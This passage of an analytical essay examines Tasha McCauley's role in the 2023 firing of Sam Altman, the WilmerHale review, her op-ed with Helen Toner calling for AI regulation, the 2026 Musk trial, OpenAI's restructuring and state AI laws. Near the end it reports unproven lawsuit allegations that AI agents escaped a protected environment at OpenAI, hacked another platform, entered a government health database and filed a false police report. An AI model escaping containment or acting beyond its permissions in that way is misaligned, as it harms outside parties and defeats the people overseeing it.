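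McCauley's interest in AI risk very likely affected how seriously she took the incidents. A director who expects AI to become dangerous will worry more about a missing safety review than one who sees ChatGPT as an ordinary product. But OpenAI's mission required its directors to take such risks seriously, so her interest in them doesn't make her vote a coup on behalf of a movement.

### The WilmerHale review

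Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. It published a summary but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) notes.

The summary, which OpenAI released along with its announcement that Altman would rejoin the board, has something for both sides.

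| Subject | WilmerHale's finding, according to OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|
| Cause of the firing | A breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust between the board and Altman |
| Causes ruled out | Concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners |
| The board's public announcement | An accurate account of its decision and reasons |
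| The board's expectations | It believed that firing Altman would ease management problems and did not expect to destabilise the company |
| The process | A shortened timetable, no advance notice to key stakeholders, no full inquiry and no chance for Altman to respond |
| The board's authority | The firing was within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" |

WilmerHale's findings about the process matched Sutskever's later testimony on almost every point. Its findings about the board's grounds were more favorable to McCauley than the headlines about OpenAI's "full confidence" in Altman implied. If the announcement was accurate, the directors really had concluded that Altman was not consistently candid with them. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

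The phrase "did not mandate removal" means only that the directors were not obliged to fire Altman. It leaves open whether firing him was reasonable, since a board can have good reasons either to keep a chief executive or to replace one.

The summary does not settle whether Altman had misled anyone. It attributes the firing to a loss of trust but describes no incidents and does not judge whether the directors were right to stop trusting him. WilmerHale may have addressed this in the full report, but outsiders have only OpenAI's summary of a review that OpenAI commissioned, so they can't check how the firm handled conflicting accounts. When asked in his deposition about the investigation's integrity, Sutskever said he had been too far removed from it to judge.

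OpenAI's new board announced several reforms at the same time, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The old directors had complained that they learned about Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund by accident and that staff were afraid to speak up, so their successors evidently thought at least some of these problems needed fixing.

McCauley and Toner responded to the review in a joint statement in March 2024. They wrote that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. They hoped the new board would govern OpenAI properly and hold it to its mission. The short statement again gave no examples, so readers learned little more about what Altman was supposed to have done than they had in November.

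### Altman's answer under oath

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, five days after the jury had watched McCauley's testimony. Molo named McCauley, Toner, Murati and Sutskever as witnesses who had accused him under oath of lying, misleading or deceiving people. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

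"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman said, as quoted in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco. He also criticised how the directors handled his removal.

He and McCauley therefore agree that trust broke down but disagree about whose fault it was. Misunderstanding plausibly explains some of the incidents, such as the alleged remark about Toner. It is a less plausible explanation for the dispute over ChatGPT's release, because the complaint was that nobody had told the board about it.

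Intent to deceive is hard to prove, and McCauley did not need to prove it to justify her vote. She could not supervise OpenAI if she couldn't rely on what Altman told her, whether he was deceiving the board or was merely careless about keeping it informed. But if carelessness was a real possibility, the directors had more reason to ask him about the incidents before they fired him.

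## Her case for regulating AI companies, from the 2024 op-ed to the 2026 trial

On 26 May 2024, two months after their statement on the WilmerHale review, McCauley and Toner argued in an op-ed for The Economist that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them. They also stood by their decision to remove Altman, citing what senior leaders had told the board, Business Insider reported.

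### The op-ed and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI had an unusual structure, with a nonprofit board, a cap on investors' returns and a stated duty to humanity, so McCauley and Toner thought that if any AI company could govern itself, OpenAI could. In their experience, that structure did not hold up against the pressure to make money. They expected companies with weaker structures to do no better, so they argued that someone outside the companies needs authority over them.

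McCauley and Toner argued that without outside regulation, nobody can count on an AI company not to put profit first, a point that The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance* also highlights. They did not say that every AI company will always put profit first, which would be much harder to defend with a single example.

They expected opponents to point out that the internet grew quickly in the 1990s while governments mostly left it alone. They thought the comparison was misleading because many leading AI scientists are worried about what they are building, whereas the internet's early engineers were mostly optimistic, and because light regulation of the internet has done serious harm.

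They first asked for two modest measures, transparency requirements and a system for tracking incidents, so that governments could see what the most advanced developers were doing. These requests fit McCauley's experience as a director who depended on executives for the facts.

McCauley and Toner also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies most and so protect the large ones from competition. The leading companies might also capture the process and get rules written to suit themselves, so policymakers needed to work independently of them. McCauley and Toner suggested that Altman's calls for regulation might be self-serving. That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't help much in judging a particular rule, since a large company may support a rule because it keeps out competitors or because it is good.

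Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board when McCauley and Toner left, replied in The Economist four days later. They called Altman "highly forthcoming" and defended the board's work on safety, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). Benzinga's *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'* reported that they rejected the former directors' claims and said the WilmerHale review had found no safety concern that warranted Altman's removal. They also pointed to OpenAI's discussions with governments around the world.

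The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accepted that some of this was true but doubted that the reply was written in good faith. A simpler objection is that the reply was mostly about Altman. McCauley's complaint was that a board can't easily tell when a chief executive is leaving things out. Taylor and Summers had worked with Altman for six months and could fairly report that he had been open with them, but their confidence in him doesn't answer that complaint. Nor does it show that the next board, or another company's board, could resist commercial pressure.

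Summers later left OpenAI's board too, in November 2025, while withdrawing from public roles (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*).

### Whether one failed board discredits self-governance

McCauley and Toner blamed profit, and the outcome of the firing is the best evidence for their view. The directors kept their legal authority throughout but still lost to a staff revolt. Microsoft's job offer strengthened the employees' bargaining position, and their shares gave them a lot to lose.

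Profit explains less well why they wanted to fire Altman. Most of their complaints were that he withheld information or said untrue things, and he held no equity in OpenAI. Commercial competition may have encouraged him to release products quickly and explain later. But people who run charities and government departments also mislead those who oversee them, and regulation aimed at the profit motive would not prevent that.

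The board's design was also at fault. OpenAI could have filled the empty seats and given the outside directors their own staff without a new law. The op-ed's assumption that OpenAI was the best case for self-governance is therefore doubtful, because its structure, though unusually ambitious, had these flaws.

Anthropic tried a different design, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and whose power over it was designed to grow over time. A Lawfare article on AI companies' governance describes the trust as one of several ways to create a body that can overrule a chief executive, but cautions that the OpenAI example shows "even that might not be enough". As far as is publicly known, the trust has not had a fight with Anthropic's management on the scale of OpenAI's, so nobody can yet say whether it works better.

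The directors also handled the firing badly. A more experienced board might have kept Altman out, or negotiated a compromise before firing anyone. This makes OpenAI weaker evidence about other companies, though perhaps not by much. A system is not very reliable if it protects the public only when part-time directors handle a crisis expertly, and McCauley and Toner said reliability was what was missing.

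The directors' main power, firing the chief executive, was a crude one. Using it put the whole company at risk, and in the end they gave up their seats rather than risk the company. Marcus takes that choice as proof that they sincerely wanted OpenAI to survive. It also suggests that a board like theirs can't threaten much, because everyone knows it doesn't want to destroy the company it controls. A regulator can fine a company, demand documents or delay a product without the employees' goodwill. So even if better directors would have won in 2023, there is still a decent case for outside regulation.

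A Lawfare analysis of the crisis took it as evidence against self-regulation in general, a view close to McCauley's. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected both to leaving such decisions to four appointed directors and to relying on the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation". It called for company governance that better represents humanity's interests. McCauley and Toner's argument doesn't rule this out. They gave reasons to distrust a company's own board, but a regulator is only one possible replacement and would also depend on the companies for much of its information.

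### What the trial added

In her deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, McCauley said it would be "very suboptimal" to leave such decisions to one chief executive, according to TechCrunch's report from the trial. This argument differs slightly from the op-ed's. The problem is now that one person has too much power, which would be a problem even if that person had no interest in money. Regulation could remedy this, but so could a stronger board.

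The trial also produced evidence about the profit motive. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company could not have pursued its mission without for-profit partnerships and structures, as one of them, Sarah Eddy, told The American Lawyer (2026). *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a 2018 email in which Musk told his co-founders something similar: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI needed giant data centres full of expensive computers.

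If they are right, a nonprofit that refused investors' money might have had no advanced AI to oversee. That is a problem for the view that OpenAI should simply have stayed a charity, but McCauley and Toner had not argued that. It arguably helps their case for regulation, because if every leading developer needs investors, all of them will face pressure from those investors. O'Brien notes that people still dispute how far profit, rather than the cost of the research, drove OpenAI's change of structure.

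David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 deal with Microsoft without properly evaluating what it got in return. McCauley was a director that year, so if he is right, she shares the responsibility. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more money, The Mendocino Voice reports. OpenAI later called three experts to rebut him, according to Piedmont Exedra.

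### What Musk had to prove, and the verdict

Before the trial, Musk was pursuing claims of breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, promissory fraud and unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims remained when the trial opened, Fortune (2026) reported. The lawsuit was not about whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

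For the charitable trust claim, Musk had to show that his donations of about $38 million had created a trust and that the defendants had broken it. In effect, a trust existed if he gave the money for a particular charitable purpose that OpenAI was bound to respect. The unjust enrichment claim was that Altman and Brockman had unfairly profited. Eddy told the jury that no evidence showed that Musk had restricted his gifts, and that Musk himself had discussed creating a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

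Musk wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the company's 2025 restructuring reversed. (Some outlets put the sum at $150 billion.)

Musk also had to have sued in time. The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit and he filed in August 2024, so the cut-off was 5 August 2021. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk said OpenAI's 2019 and 2021 deals with Microsoft had not seemed a problem to him, and that only the 2023 deal made him realise what had happened.

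On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the case, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust also failed. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The Decoder (2026) reported.

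The jury did not rule on McCauley's account or on Musk's allegations. Jurors found that both claims were filed too late, and the verdict form then required them to skip every remaining question, according to Exlitem. OpenAI's win therefore does not show that the jurors believed Altman over his former directors.

Even a verdict on the merits would have been only indirect evidence about her. Molo used the firing to attack Altman's credibility and told the jury that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman". But jurors could have believed everything McCauley said about Altman and still decided that Musk's donations had no conditions attached.

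### OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which is still for-profit but must by law consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and owns a large share of it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices at both. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plans for about a year and obtained commitments from OpenAI. The foundation says these commitments strengthened its governance.

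This is mixed evidence for McCauley's argument. The nonprofit kept its control, so self-governance survived, but public officials helped set the terms. They could do so because OpenAI started as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. They don't have that authority over Google or Meta, which were never charities. The outcome therefore supports outside oversight but isn't a model for the whole industry.

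The new structure leaves some old problems in place. Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the board of the company it oversees. Molo, arguing Musk's case, told the jury that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mostly made grants. If the Foundation's directors have few staff, they may depend on the company for information, much as McCauley did.

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded a research nonprofit and worked on testing AI models for the US government. McCauley had wanted such an appointment in 2023, when the old board considered Christiano and other safety researchers but failed to add them.

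How much power he has is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation's announcement describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's. He does have a vote on the Foundation's board, which controls the company. One more expert can ask better questions, but he can't alone make executives answer them or stop employees from threatening to leave.

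His appointment to OpenAI's board also weakens outside oversight, because the government can now use his expertise much less. Christiano remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, but he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and everything else to do with OpenAI.

### State laws and the federal position

California came closest to what the op-ed had asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Employees who report dangers are protected. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500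 million in annual revenue, which addresses much of McCauley and Toner's concern about burdening small firms.

SB 53 would have addressed only some of what troubled McCauley in 2023. A company that skips a safety review it publicly promised, as OpenAI allegedly did with the GPT-4 test in India, might be breaking the law. But the law covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and by outside estimates GPT-4 fell below the threshold. The law also doesn't require a chief executive to tell directors about a product before its release.

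New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

The federal government has instead resisted regulation. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By November 2026 he was saying he did not mind guardrails, but he also told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". McCauley and Toner had called on governments to act, and in the United States mainly the states have done so.

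Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 made allegations relevant to the argument. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's law against unfair business practices. They alleged in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that hundreds of AI agents had escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also said that one agent got into an Australian government health database and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Four days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "endangered the public" by developing AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

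No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they hold up, they support McCauley's view that the problem goes beyond one chief executive, since the nonprofits are suing companies with very different boards and owners. But they also suggest that the transparency rules she and Toner proposed may be a good place for regulation to start but are probably not enough. SB 53 was already in force in July, and a duty to report incidents did not prevent them.

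McCauley does not appear to have commented publicly on the restructuring, the state laws or the new lawsuits. Since May 2024, she appears to have made no public statements on AI policy apart from the op-ed and her deposition, and to have taken no new public role. Toner has given interviews and explained her views at length, so some of what people take to be their shared position may be only Toner's.
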